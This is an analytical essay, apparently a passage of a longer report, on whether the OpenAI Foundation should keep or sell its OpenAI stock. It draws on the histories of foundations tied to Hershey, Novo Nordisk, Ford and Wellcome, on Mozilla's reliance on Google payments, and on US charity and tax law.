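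Loyalty can keep a foundation from selling its shares even when its charter allows it to. In Hershey, Pennsylvania, a charitable trust controls the chocolate company, where many families have worked for generations. August Memmi, a local official, told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that if the company went away, "we lose that identity". OpenAI's directors may feel a similar attachment to a company that several of them have overseen for years.

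A foundation may also keep its shares for control, because if they carry the votes, it can't sell them and still choose the directors. But a charity can guard a company's purpose without any claim on its profits. Eldar and Ørberg describe a nonprofit with a single "golden share" in Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, that lets it veto fundamental changes. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares serve a similar purpose, so the foundation mostly doesn't need its ordinary stock for control, although that stock does help it stop other shareholders from removing directors.

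The people who run a foundation often come from the company whose shares it holds. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, has former company executives on its board. They understand the business, but they may find it hard to believe that the foundation would be better off without the shares. In 1965 the US Treasury described a worse problem, in which a donor influences both the foundation and the company and owns shares personally. If the company gets into trouble, the foundation ought to sell quickly, but a sale would lower the price of the donor's own shares.

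OpenAI's employees and investors would have reason to dislike a large sale by the OpenAI Foundation because it would almost certainly push the price down. Buyers might also wonder whether the foundation was selling because of something it learned by sitting in on the company's safety reviews. These are good reasons for a foundation to sell slowly, but not to avoid selling altogether.

Past gains are probably the most tempting reason to hold. The OpenAI Foundation's stock roughly doubled in value in about a year, and a director who had sold half of it at the start would now have to defend that decision. But past gains do little to predict future ones, and they strengthen the case for selling because the foundation now has more to lose.

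Eldar and Ørberg think the main economic reason is steady income. In a recession, a diversified portfolio falls in value and pays smaller dividends, so a foundation that relies on one may have to sell investments at low prices to pay for its grants. A foundation that controls a company with loyal customers can have the company keep paying dividends. Novo Nordisk's market value fell substantially in 2024, but its profit rose by 21%.

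That explains why foundations own companies that sell watches, furniture, beer and insulin, but not why the OpenAI Foundation owns part of a company that lost $10.9 billion in one quarter and could lose its customers to a competitor with a better model.

Even a foundation with a profitable company may collect little from it. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of the country's business-owning foundations made no distributions in 1982. Foundations put 78% of their income that year into strengthening their finances. Denmark tightened its law two years later, and its regulators now order foundations to pay out when they hoard. In one case, a foundation's wholly owned company had distributed only 6% of its surplus, and half of that went to purposes other than the foundation's own.

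### What one volatile share can do to a grant budget

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and has promised to give away $5 million at the end of every year. It can hold a diversified portfolio, which has an even chance each year of rising 22% or falling 8%, or shares in a single company, which have an even chance each year of rising 57% or falling 43%. Both grow 7% a year on average. The table shows how much the foundation has left after two years of grants, in millions of dollars.

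| The two years | Diversified portfolio | Single share |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 137.7 | 233.6 |
| Good, bad | 102.6 | 81.6 |
| Bad, good | 101.1 | 76.6 |
| Bad, bad | 75.0 | 24.6 |

The average is $104.1 million in both columns. But with the single share, the foundation ends up poorer than it started in three of the four cases, and one very lucky case raises the average. A share that rises by 57% and then falls by 43% loses about a tenth of its value, so a good year doesn't cancel a bad one. The foundation also has to sell more shares to pay for its grants when the price is low.

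After two bad years, the diversified foundation can keep making the same grants, since a 7% return on $75 million is slightly more than it gives away each year. The other foundation has $24.6 million left, which would pay for only six more years of grants even if it grew by a steady 7%.

In standard finance theory, keeping the shares looks like a bad bargain. Investors can avoid the risks peculiar to one company by buying shares in many, so they shouldn't expect a higher average return for bearing those risks. A foundation might still keep its shares if it had good reason to think the company would do better than the market expects, though most investors who hold stock in only one company probably think that about theirs.

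The OpenAI Foundation is a long way from running out of money. It promised $1 billion in grants over a year, which is less than 0.4% of the likely value of its stock. If the stock lost 90% of its value, the Foundation would still have $26 billion to $29 billion, just enough to give away the $25 billion it has promised. But it would have to abandon most of what it might have done beyond that.

The timing of such a loss could be worse than its size. One of the Foundation's stated causes is protecting people from the risks of AI. If an OpenAI model caused a serious accident, OpenAI's shares would probably fall, and the Foundation would have much less money just when people most needed its help.

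### American law on owning one company

Congress restricted foundations' business holdings in 1969. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, it wanted to stop people from keeping control of a business by setting up a private foundation and transferring the business to it. A private foundation is, roughly, a charity that gets most of its money from one donor or a few. The limits, in section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, work like this:

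1. A private foundation can generally own 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders own. (The law calls them "disqualified persons", and they include major donors, the foundation's managers and their families.)
2. The combined limit rises to 35% if people unconnected with the foundation control the company.
3. A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift has five years to get rid of the excess. The government can allow five more years if the gift is unusually large and complicated.
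4. A foundation that keeps the excess owes a tax of 10% of its value, and then 200% if it still hasn't sold.

The 200% tax makes the limit a ban in practice, but the limit doesn't apply to a business whose work is closely related to the foundation's charitable purpose.

In 2018 Congress added an exception that suits Newman's Own, a food company that gives its profits to charity. A private foundation can own all of a company's voting stock, provided it didn't buy its stake and the company gives the foundation its net operating income every year, minus a reasonable reserve. The foundation's major donors and their relatives can't work for the company or sit on its board. Most of the foundation's directors must be people who aren't directors or officers of the company.

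These limits don't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it kept that status after the restructuring. The Foundation is also exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion, about 200 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025.

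If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would probably be over the limit on business holdings. It owns an estimated 21% to 23% of the company in ordinary stock, and its Class N shares are the only ones that elect directors. It could argue that building safe AI is its charitable purpose, so the company is a related business. Eldar and Ørberg note that, before the restructuring, OpenAI could treat income from products such as ChatGPT as related to its mission under a separate tax rule.

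The OpenAI Foundation would find it harder to qualify for the 2018 exception, in which Congress let a foundation own a whole company only if fewer than half of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. As far as outsiders know, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

Section 4943 is a poor tool against the conflict of interest at OpenAI because it mainly limits votes. If a foundation and its insiders together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, the foundation can own any amount of its non-voting stock. A private foundation could keep most of its wealth in an AI company and still comply with the law. Congress was mainly concerned with donors who used charities to keep control of their businesses, and less with charities whose investments might bias their judgment.

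The duty to diversify comes from state law. Nearly every state, including Delaware and California, has a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), which covers how charities invest. Wisconsin's version requires a charity to diversify a fund unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, not diversifying would better serve the fund's purposes. The charity must also consider whether an asset has a special relationship to its charitable purposes. Utah's version includes the same duty to diversify and also requires a charity that receives property to decide within a reasonable time whether to keep it.

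The act doesn't apply to program-related investments, according to *Understanding UPMIFA*, by the law firm MSK. A charity makes these investments mainly to do its charitable work and only secondarily to earn money. A typical example is a loan fund for very poor borrowers.

The Foundation's Class N shares seem to fit this exclusion easily, since they give it power over OpenAI's conduct and it doesn't hold them for income. The ordinary stock fits much less well, because Bret Taylor presented it as the source of the Foundation's grants, which is what an investment is for. The Foundation could still argue that the stock helps protect its control, but that is a weak justification for holding well over $200 billion of it.

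If the ordinary stock is an investment, the directors need special circumstances to justify keeping it. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charities* calls this exception vague and says it would seem to support a portfolio made up entirely of mission-related investments. So the directors could probably defend keeping the stock by pointing to its close connection with their mission. They could also reasonably say that they can't sell so much of it quickly.

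The first defence relies on the shares' connection with the Foundation's safety mission, which is also the main objection to keeping them. UPMIFA is about prudent investment, so a judge applying it would mostly consider the financial risk of holding the shares rather than whether they distort the Foundation's judgement.

### Hershey's blocked sale

In July 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust tried to diversify. The trust pays for a boarding school for children in need, and more than half of its wealth was in Hershey stock. When the trustees announced plans to sell their controlling stake, the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

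Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court, arguing that a sale could devastate the town, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. He won a preliminary injunction, the trustees gave up, and the price fell to $65.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. They used an event study, which compares how a share price moves after news with how it would otherwise have been expected to move. By this measure, the announcement of the sale raised the price by more than 25% and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They also estimated that the intervention left in place about $850 million of "agency costs" at the trust, meaning value a charity loses when the people in charge don't do what is best for its beneficiaries.

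Milton Hershey's wishes were a weak argument against the sale. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which is scathing about Fisher's intervention, says that he considered selling the company more than once and always meant his wealth to go first to the orphans at his school.

But Klick and Sitkoff also concluded that society as a whole was worse off, which is harder to accept. A buyer might have paid more for Hershey because it planned to close factories. The share price would then have risen partly at the workers' expense, but an event study measures only the shareholders' gain. Fisher may have been thinking of the election, but he was also considering people who owned no shares, as an overseer of an AI company is supposed to do.

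Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable calls this argument novel. It was a stretch for a trust that exists to help orphans, but it would fit the OpenAI Foundation much better, because the Foundation's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. An attorney general could use it to stop the Foundation from selling its shares, or to object that it hadn't sold them. The Financial Times, quoted in Jones's *Enterprise Foundations*, called Hershey the closest American analogue to OpenAI and warned that such supervision can be unpredictable.

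### Two drug companies and their foundations

The Lilly Endowment in Indianapolis is the best example of why a foundation might never sell its shares. The Lilly family set it up in 1937 with shares in its drug company, Eli Lilly, and the Endowment still has most of its wealth in them. It owns roughly a tenth of the company, so the 20% limit hasn't forced it to sell. In the 2020s, Lilly's diabetes and weight-loss drugs raised the share price several-fold and made the Endowment one of the richest foundations in the world. If its directors had diversified in 2019, it would have had tens of billions of dollars less for charity.

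They would still have been right to worry in 2019. Foundations that kept their shares in failing companies are now small or gone, so they rarely come up when people discuss whether to sell.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation profited from the same kind of drug for a while. In the 1990s and 2000s, its company, Novo Nordisk, was losing customers to competitors and considered merging with several of them, including Bayer and Johnson & Johnson. The Foundation's board refused to give up control unless clear evidence showed that a sale would leave the Foundation much better off. The company kept working on GLP-1 drugs after Roche, Eli Lilly and others had dropped similar projects because of severe side effects. This work led to Ozempic and Wegovy, and Novo Nordisk became Europe's largest drug company.

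Eldar and Ørberg attribute the decision to the Foundation's desire for more long-term income and its directors' knowledge of medicine. They also call it a risky gamble. A foundation that depends on one company may not want that company to avoid risk.

Then Eli Lilly overtook Novo Nordisk with drugs of its own. By 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half of their peak value. The company dismissed its chief executive in May of that year. In October its chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, after failing to agree with the Foundation about how much of the board to replace. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had once run the company, became the company's chair too. The Foundation could insist on the changes it wanted because it has about three-quarters of the votes, although it owns little more than a quarter of the shares. If it had also owned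 a large stake in Eli Lilly, gains on those shares would have offset some of its losses.

The OpenAI Foundation also holds about a quarter of a company's stock and can choose its directors. Novo Nordisk is good evidence that a foundation can actually use such power, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation used it because the company was doing badly in the market. That doesn't show that a foundation would act as firmly against a company that was making a lot of money while endangering the public.

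The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that critics of OpenAI contrast it with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which they say has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. Their point about grants is fair, but the claim of independence is hard to maintain now that the same man chairs the boards of both the foundation and Novo Nordisk.

### How foundation-owned companies behave

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career studying companies that foundations own, which are unusually common in Denmark. In 2021, he and Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, found that the Danish ones perform strongly, although standard theory predicts that they will do badly because their owners have weak incentives and limited access to capital. In other work, Thomsen and his colleagues found that these companies borrow less, change their managers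 less often and survive longer than other companies.

Some of these results may have little to do with foundation ownership. Founders tend to leave a foundation a company that is already successful, and a company with little debt is harder to bankrupt. Still, the results count against the hope that the OpenAI Foundation's directors will care less about profit because they can't keep it. Danish foundation directors generally can't keep the profits either, and their companies still seem to pursue them effectively.

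The low debt suggests that foundations are careful not to lose the company altogether. At OpenAI, the same caution would help mainly against accidents big enough to ruin the company.

There is some evidence that foundation-owned companies behave better than others. Thomsen and Børsting found that the Danish ones have better reputations, pay their employees more and keep them longer. Hwang and Lund (2025) argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a sense of purpose helps explain why businesses without controlling shareholders do so well.

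Eldar and Ørberg disagree. They think companies such as Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea try to make as much money as their competitors do, and that the good comes from the foundations' grants. Jones writes more bluntly that in Europe a charitable parent can be "just as ruthless and exploitative as the best capitalist". A foundation can own a brewery for generations and do a lot of good with the profits without making beer any safer. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, pays for scientific research with the profits from beer, which also harms people who don't drink it, such as the victims of drunk drivers.

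Good treatment of employees also doesn't show that a company would give up profit to protect outsiders, since well-paid staff may work harder and stay longer. A more informative study would compare how much foundation-owned companies and their competitors pollute, or how quickly they recall dangerous products.

Eldar and Ørberg distinguish foundations that own a company for its income from those that control one to make it serve a social purpose. They wrote mostly about OpenAI before its October 2025 restructuring and put it in the second group, but they add that the restructuring appears to move it towards the first. On their account, a board that concentrates on growth can serve an income-seeking foundation well but would fail one whose purpose is to restrain the company. The OpenAI Foundation now has to both earn income from the company and restrain it, so its directors can defend almost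 any amount of growth by pointing to the income.

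## Foundations that sold: Ford, Wellcome and others

The Ford Foundation took 18 years to sell its shares in the Ford Motor Company, and the Wellcome Trust took nine to sell its shares in the drug company Wellcome. Each originally owned most or all of a very large business. The trustees who chose to sell mainly wanted safer and more flexible finances. Both foundations have since described the sales as steps towards independence, a claim that is harder to confirm.

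### A foundation with 88% of the shares and no votes

By 1935 the top rate of American estate tax had reached 70%. Henry Ford and his son Edsel owned nearly all of the Ford Motor Company, and their heirs would have had to sell most of it to pay the tax. That year the company divided its stock into a nonvoting class with 95% of the shares and a voting class with the other 5%, according to *Ford Motor Company Stockholders and Stock, 1903-1956*, a record of the company's owners from The Henry Ford museum.

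Edsel set up the Ford Foundation the next year with $25,000. After he and his father died, in 1943 and 1947, their non-voting shares went to the foundation and their voting shares went to the family. By 1950 the foundation had 3,089,908 shares, about 88% of the company, but no votes. Susie Pak, a historian writing in Financial History (2017), says the Fords used the foundation partly to keep control of the company.

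The foundation therefore depended on whatever dividend the family-run company chose to pay. In 1950 it received $86.6 million, according to Time's *Ford Stock for Sale*. But Pak says it could never be sure of the next dividend, which made it hard to plan grants. In 1954 it decided to sell a third of its shares.

Few investors wanted shares without votes, and the New York Stock Exchange would not list them. But if the foundation's shares had simply gained votes, the family would have lost control. The foundation's finance committee met almost 20 times that year to work out a solution. Charles Wilson, the committee's chairman, negotiated for the foundation. Sidney Weinberg of Goldman Sachs advised the family, and went through more than 50 plans before both sides agreed, according to Financial History. Wilson and Weinberg were close friends. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, had an interest on both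 sides, since he ran the company and was a trustee of the foundation.

Under the agreement, a foundation share would gain a vote when the foundation sold it to the public. The new public shares would have 60% of the votes, and the family the other 40%. The family felt the public had a right to buy shares in the company and know how much it earned, according to Time's *The Ford Family Sells*.

The family was also paid in stock, receiving 21 new shares for each of its old voting shares, while each non-voting share became only 15 new ones. This raised the family's stake in the company from 10.4% to 12.1%, a gain of nearly $60 million at the price the public later paid. Almost all of that came from the foundation, whose stake fell from 88.4% to 86.7%. In effect, the foundation paid about $59 million for votes it would never cast itself, because its shares were much easier to sell with votes attached.

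### Eighteen years of selling

In January 1956 the Ford Foundation sold 10.2 million Ford shares to 722 firms at $63 each, and the firms resold them to the public at $64.50. It was the largest offering of common stock up to that time, according to Goldman Sachs' *1956 Ford IPO*. Ford gained about 300,000 new shareholders, and the foundation received $642.6 million for 22% of its stake. Pak (2017) says the foundation gave about $500 million to colleges, hospitals and medical schools, so much of the proceeds went to grants rather than other investments.

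The Ford Foundation (1965) reported that it had made seven public offerings of Ford shares and still owned 35.5% of the company. It did not plan another offering, but it had begun selling shares every month to a savings plan for Ford's salaried employees and had paid some of its grants in Ford shares instead of cash.

All this selling doesn't seem to have hurt the share price much, though the price might have risen further if the foundation had sold nothing. The foundation sold six million shares in its 1965 financial year at $50.59 each. Ford had split every share in two in 1962, so this was equivalent to about $101 per pre-split share, 57% more than the first buyers had paid in 1956.

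After nine years, the foundation still relied heavily on Ford. Ford dividends made up 61% of its income in 1965, and Ford stock was more than half of its investments at market prices.

The Ford Foundation's total income grew from an average of $61 million a year in the early 1950s to $145 million in 1965. It might have grown more without the sales, because Ford Motor had raised its dividend so much that the foundation's original shares would have paid roughly $180 million to $210 million in 1965. The difference isn't a fair measure of what diversification cost, because by then the foundation had spent about $848 million more than its income since 1936, much of which it gave away.

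The foundation couldn't keep spending at that rate. Time reported that McGeorge Bundy, who became its president after working in the White House, cut its grants from $362 million a year to about $200 million.

The Ford Foundation sold its last Ford shares in 1974, according to Unlocking the Airwaves' *Ford Foundation*. By then the law probably required it to sell. The 1969 limits on foundations' business holdings count the votes of a donor's family, and the 1956 agreement had given the Ford family 40% of the votes, twice what the law generally allows. Other American foundations that have sold their holdings since 1969 may have faced similar pressure, so their sales are weak evidence that they wanted independence.

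Selling its Ford shares did not protect the Ford Foundation from a general fall in share prices. Cramer (1975) reported in *Ford's Troubles Are Harvard's, Too* that the foundation had taken "a real beating on the market" over the previous couple of years, and that Harvard, one of its biggest beneficiaries, was affected.

### Wellcome sells to a competitor

Henry Wellcome, an American who built a drug company in Britain, died in 1936. His will left the whole company to five trustees, with instructions on how to spend the income, according to SourceWatch's *Wellcome Trust*. Most of it was for medical research and some for the history of medicine. Unlike the Ford Foundation, the Wellcome Trust had both the company's profits and voting control.

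The Wellcome Trust kept the entire company for about fifty years. The Independent later reported that in the 1980s the trustees became increasingly worried about having all the charity's investments in one company. In February 1986 they floated the company on the London Stock Exchange.

The offer document, Wellcome Collection's *Wellcome plc* (1986), advertised up to 210.8 million shares at £1.20 each, which would have raised £253 million. The trust raised about £200 million. The company also sold shares, which probably explains the difference.

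The trust still owned 73.6% of the company in 1992, when it asked the High Court for permission to sell more. In May the court allowed it to sell up to 417 million shares, which would reduce its stake to 25%, according to The Pharma Letter's *WELLCOME SELL-OFF SANCTIONED* (1992). The trust raised £2.3 billion that July, according to the Wellcome Collection, the trust's museum and library. It still had 39.5% in January 1995, so it apparently sold only about 70% of what the court had allowed.

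These figures imply a price of just under £8 a share, about a third below the February 1992 peak of £11.58 but more than six times the 1986 price. The shares sold for £200 million in 1986 would have brought in about £1.3 billion six years later. The trustees couldn't have known that in 1986, and they still made a great deal of money from the rise because they had kept most of the company.

Glaxo, a larger British drug company, initiated the last sale. In January 1995 it bid for Wellcome after the trust had agreed to accept the offer for its own 39.5%, subject to the High Court's approval. The Pharma Letter's *Glaxo bids L8.9 billion to take over Wellcome* gives the terms as £722 in cash and 47 Glaxo shares for every 100 Wellcome shares. At Glaxo's share price just before the announcement, the offer was worth about £10.24 per Wellcome share, 49% more than Wellcome's last price.

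Wellcome's board opposed the bid (Bagley and Khanna, 1995, *The Sale of Wellcome plc (A)*). The Independent reported that the company was extremely irritated, partly because its executives had worked hard to make the trust's 1992 sale a success. The trust said it would accept the bid unless Wellcome produced information that changed the mind of Robert Fleming, the bank advising the trust.

The bank had a conflict of interest of its own. One of its arms, Fleming Asset Management, held £143.5 million of Wellcome shares, according to The Independent's *Trust adviser holds Wellcome stake*. That was only about 1.5% of the company, but Fleming was advising the largest shareholder on a decision that would affect the value of its own funds. Its advice may still have been good, since analysts doubted that Wellcome could find any evidence that the price was too low.

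The sale went through, and Wellcome became part of Glaxo. *A Wellcome injection of funds* (Wilkie, 1995) put the trust's wealth after the sale at £6.8 billion, which made it the richest medical research charity in the world. At about the same time, The Independent put its income at around £220 million a year. The trust's portfolio is now worth about £38 billion.

The trust did very well from the sale, but a competitor absorbed the company it had owned for half a century. That may not matter much if a foundation owns a company only for its income, but a foundation meant to restrain the company would, by selling, transfer its votes to a buyer who may have no interest in restraint. Trustees will also find it hard to refuse a 49% premium to keep control when the money could pay for a lot of medical research.

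### Whether selling made them more independent

The Ford Foundation's 1965 annual report said the foundation "neither controls, nor is controlled by, any business enterprise". This was technically defensible, since its Ford shares had no votes. But the foundation still owned more than a third of the company, and two of its fifteen trustees were Henry Ford II, the company's chairman, and his brother Benson, a vice president.

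The Ford Foundation now says it became independent through a deliberate process that Henry Ford II guided. By its account, it first took on an international mission, then brought in trustees from outside the family, then moved to New York in 1953, and eventually sold its Ford shares. The earlier changes may have done more than the sale to make it independent. If affiliation biases trustees as it did the people in the auditing experiments, putting outsiders on the board could matter as much as selling the shares.

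Henry Ford II stayed on the board until 1976, two years after the last sale. *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement*, by Ford and Walker, gives the usual account, which is that he found the foundation's work and culture imperious and unaccountable. In his resignation letter, he reminded the other trustees that the foundation "exists and thrives on the fruits of our economic system", according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that sympathizes with his complaint.

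His argument doesn't depend on the foundation owning Ford shares. A diversified foundation still gets its money from business, so he thought it owed something to capitalism. A foundation with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to protect any one of them, but it might hesitate to support a policy that would make all of them less profitable.

It is difficult to show that the Ford Foundation spoke more freely about cars after it sold its Ford Motor shares. The best example of the foundation offending a related industry dates from before it had sold them all. In 1972 it created the Energy Policy Project to help develop a national energy policy. The following year William Tavoulareas, the president of the oil company Mobil, attacked the project's preliminary report as biased and dangerous, according to Climate Files.

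Car makers also care about energy policy, because the price of petrol affects which cars people buy. So the foundation was willing to pay for work that could have hurt Ford while it still owned Ford shares. But by 1972 it had been selling those shares for 16 years, and it might have been more timid when nearly all its money came from Ford. The example suggests that a foundation can annoy powerful companies before it has sold everything, but we can't tell from it how much the earlier sales helped.

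In 2019 Henry Ford III, who then worked on corporate strategy at the Ford Motor Company, became the first family member on the Ford Foundation's board since his grandfather resigned. That job could give him a personal conflict of interest, but the foundation no longer has a fortune in Ford shares, so the other trustees can outvote him without making the foundation poorer.

Wellcome, as the trust now calls itself, says the proceeds of the sale gave it "financial independence". It also says it works with GlaxoSmithKline, the successor to its old company, just as it works with many other healthcare companies. That is believable. When the trust owned a drug company, a study it funded could have made it poorer by showing that one of the company's drugs didn't work. After the sale, the same study would have cost the trust much less, though it might still have lost some money because nearly a third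 of Glaxo's offer was in Glaxo shares.

But this is only a reason to expect Wellcome to be more impartial, and doesn't show that it was. Neither foundation's own history mentions it criticizing its old company after the sale in a way it would not have dared to before. Such cases would be hard to find even if selling had made a difference, because a foundation that holds back to protect its shares doesn't usually say so.

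### Control that survives a sale

Neither foundation had a duty to stop its company from selling dangerous products. The Ford Foundation couldn't have recalled a car. The Wellcome Trust could have used its votes to change the company's management, but its job was to spend the income on research. So neither sale shows whether an overseer with a safety veto becomes stricter once it sells its shares.

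These cases do show that a foundation can sell a very large part of a company. The Ford Foundation sold 19% of Ford in a single offering, and the Wellcome Trust sold about 34% of Wellcome in July 1992. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group falls between the two as a percentage, but it is much larger in dollars. The Ford Foundation's entire holding was worth about $3 billion in 1956, or roughly $33 billion in 2023 dollars, while the OpenAI Foundation's stock is worth well over $200 billion.

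Selling was also easier for the Ford Foundation because it had no control to lose. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, but its Class N shares would let it keep most of that control if it sold its ordinary stock.

In this respect the OpenAI Foundation resembles the Ford family more than the Ford Foundation. The family had 40% of the votes with 12% of the shares. According to Time, its votes would fall to 30% if it had fewer than 2.7 million of its special shares, and below 1.5 million it would have one vote per share, like everyone else. It started with about 6.5 million, so it could have sold more than half of them and kept its 40% of the votes.

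Investors accepted these terms eagerly, even though they knew the family could keep its power while selling most of its shares. They could still expect the Fords to want the company to make money. Investors might be more reluctant to buy shares in a company whose directors are chosen by a charity with no financial stake in it and a duty to put safety first.

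## Dependence through revenue: Mozilla and Google

The Ford Foundation ended its dependence on one company by selling shares. The Mozilla Foundation can't do that with Google, because its dependence comes from a contract. Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser.

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Mozilla has no formal power over Google, which funds it. But Mozilla campaigns for privacy and competition on the internet, which often puts it at odds with Google, and its Firefox browser competes with Google's Chrome.

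### Where the money comes from

A group of programmers led by former engineers from Netscape, an early browser company, created the Mozilla Foundation in 2003. The Foundation released Firefox in 2004 and a year later set up the Mozilla Corporation, a wholly owned subsidiary that runs the browser as a business. Firefox once had 32% of the American desktop market. Its share has since fallen, but it still has more than 200 million users a month, according to Mozilla's (2025) brief in the American antitrust case against Google.

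In 2024, the latest year with audited accounts, the Mozilla Foundation and its subsidiaries took in $680 million, according to Clubic's *50 millions d'utilisateurs perdus, Mozilla investit 1 milliard $ pour défier Google*. Search engines paid $498 million of that in royalties, investments earned $95 million, and subscriptions and advertising brought in $66 million. They spent $588 million.

Google probably paid Mozilla about $485 million, which was 71% of Mozilla's $680 million total revenue and nearly all of its search royalties. Security.NL's *Mozilla boekt dankzij Google-deal recordomzet van 680 miljoen dollar* puts Google's share of total revenue at 86%, up from 85% the year before. But search royalties, subscriptions and advertising together made up only 83% of the total, so the 86% figure probably leaves out investment income, and the $485 million estimate assumes that it does.

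Little of this money goes to the Foundation. The Corporation paid it $23 million in royalties in 2024 for using Mozilla's trademarks. Mozilla reported that in 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from its companies and $7.8 million in donations and grants. But the Foundation has more at stake than its royalties, because Firefox is its main means of influencing the internet.

Mozilla had $1.09 billion in investments at the end of 2024. That would sustain it for about two and a half years if Google stopped paying and Mozilla changed nothing else.

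Mozilla knows this is a risk and has been looking for other income, including from AI and start-ups. But it told the court that it will only carry advertising that protects people's privacy, which limits how much it can earn and makes it more dependent on Google's money.

### What Mozilla told the court

In 2020 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over the deals that made it the default search engine in Firefox, on Apple's devices and elsewhere. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and in the advertisements shown beside search results. The government then asked him to bar Google for ten years from paying anyone to distribute its search engine.

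Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that such a ban would be an "existential threat". It would remove about 85% of Mozilla's American revenue. He feared a "downward spiral" in which people abandoned Firefox until it went out of business. Mehta later cited this passage, according to Techdirt's *Judge Mehta’s Google Antitrust Remedies*.

Mozilla could sell the default to Microsoft's Bing instead. But Muhlheim expected Microsoft to pay less over time if Google could no longer bid against it, and Mozilla thought its users would object. In an experiment in 2021 and 2022, Mozilla switched some users' default from Google to Bing, and about 35.5% of them changed it again, mostly back to Google.

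Mozilla presented the experiment as proof that its users prefer Google. But nearly two-thirds of the users switched to Bing stayed with it, which also shows how powerful a default is, and Google pays for that power. The users who stayed accounted for far fewer searches and ad clicks than those who went back to Google. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Bing would earn Mozilla less money, but weaker evidence that most users would mind the change.

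In its brief, Mozilla supported neither side and asked Mehta to exempt independent browsers, meaning those whose developers don't also make phones or operating systems. Their deals with Google covered only 2.3% of its American searches. The government's own economist estimated that banning payments to them would move 0.6% of the market to other search engines.

In September 2025 Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for default placement. Google can keep paying browser developers, phone networks and device manufacturers if the deals aren't exclusive and last no more than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Mehta thought a ban could seriously harm these companies. Some of them might also have kept Google as the default without being paid, which would have saved Google a lot of money. Kimmelman,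 in an abstract on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, objects that Mehta identified the payments as the central anticompetitive conduct and then let them continue.

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the Justice Department and the states asked the appeals court to consider a ban on the payments (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). According to Clubic's *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*, the department has responded to concerns like Mozilla's by saying that restoring competition in search takes priority over side effects on other markets. If the department wins, Mehta will have to decide about the payments again.

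Mozilla filed another brief in August, warning that a ban might force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026). In the autumn the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The last renewal that Security.NL reported of Mozilla's contract with Google was at the end of 2023. If Mehta's one-year limit stands, Mozilla, which criticizes Google's products, will have to renew the contract every year.

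### Whether the money changed Mozilla's position

Mozilla, which campaigns for competition on the internet, asked a court to let Google, a monopolist, keep paying it. Mozilla's accounts made this request predictable, and Google used it to support its own case. In *DOJ's extreme proposals will hurt consumers and America's tech leadership*, Google quoted Muhlheim's warning that the proposals would "put Firefox out of business". In its appeal, Google said that Apple and Mozilla had "sensibly chose[n]" its search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

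Clubic puts Google's payments to all its partners at more than $26 billion a year. Mozilla's $485 million is less than 2% of that, so Muhlheim's testimony mostly helped protect other companies' income and Google's position as the default search engine in their products.

But Mozilla had a good argument that a remedy for Google's monopoly in search could leave Google stronger in browsers if Mozilla could no longer afford Gecko, the browser engine Firefox runs on. A browser engine is the code that turns a web page into text and pictures on a screen. Developers make sure their websites work with the most popular engines, so the owners of those engines have a lot of influence over how the web works. Microsoft has abandoned its own engine and now builds its browser on Google's. The only engines left are Gecko, Google's Chromium and Apple's WebKit.

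Campaigners who wanted Google to lose the case disagree about whether to ban these deals with browser makers. Open Web Advocacy called the government's case compelling but warned in *Break Google’s Search Monopoly without Breaking the Web* that a total ban could severely damage the web. The American Antitrust Institute asks for a ban in *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026). So opposing a ban isn't by itself evidence of bias. Mehta reached the same conclusion as Mozilla about the payments, although he relied partly on Mozilla's evidence.

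Mozilla had both financial and mission-related reasons to favour the payments, and we can't tell from its position alone which mattered more. The exemption it requested in 2025 is a little more revealing. It was close to the minimum needed to protect Gecko, and would have let Mehta cut off Google's payments to Apple. This suggests that Mozilla cared about browsers and wasn't trying to do Google a favour.

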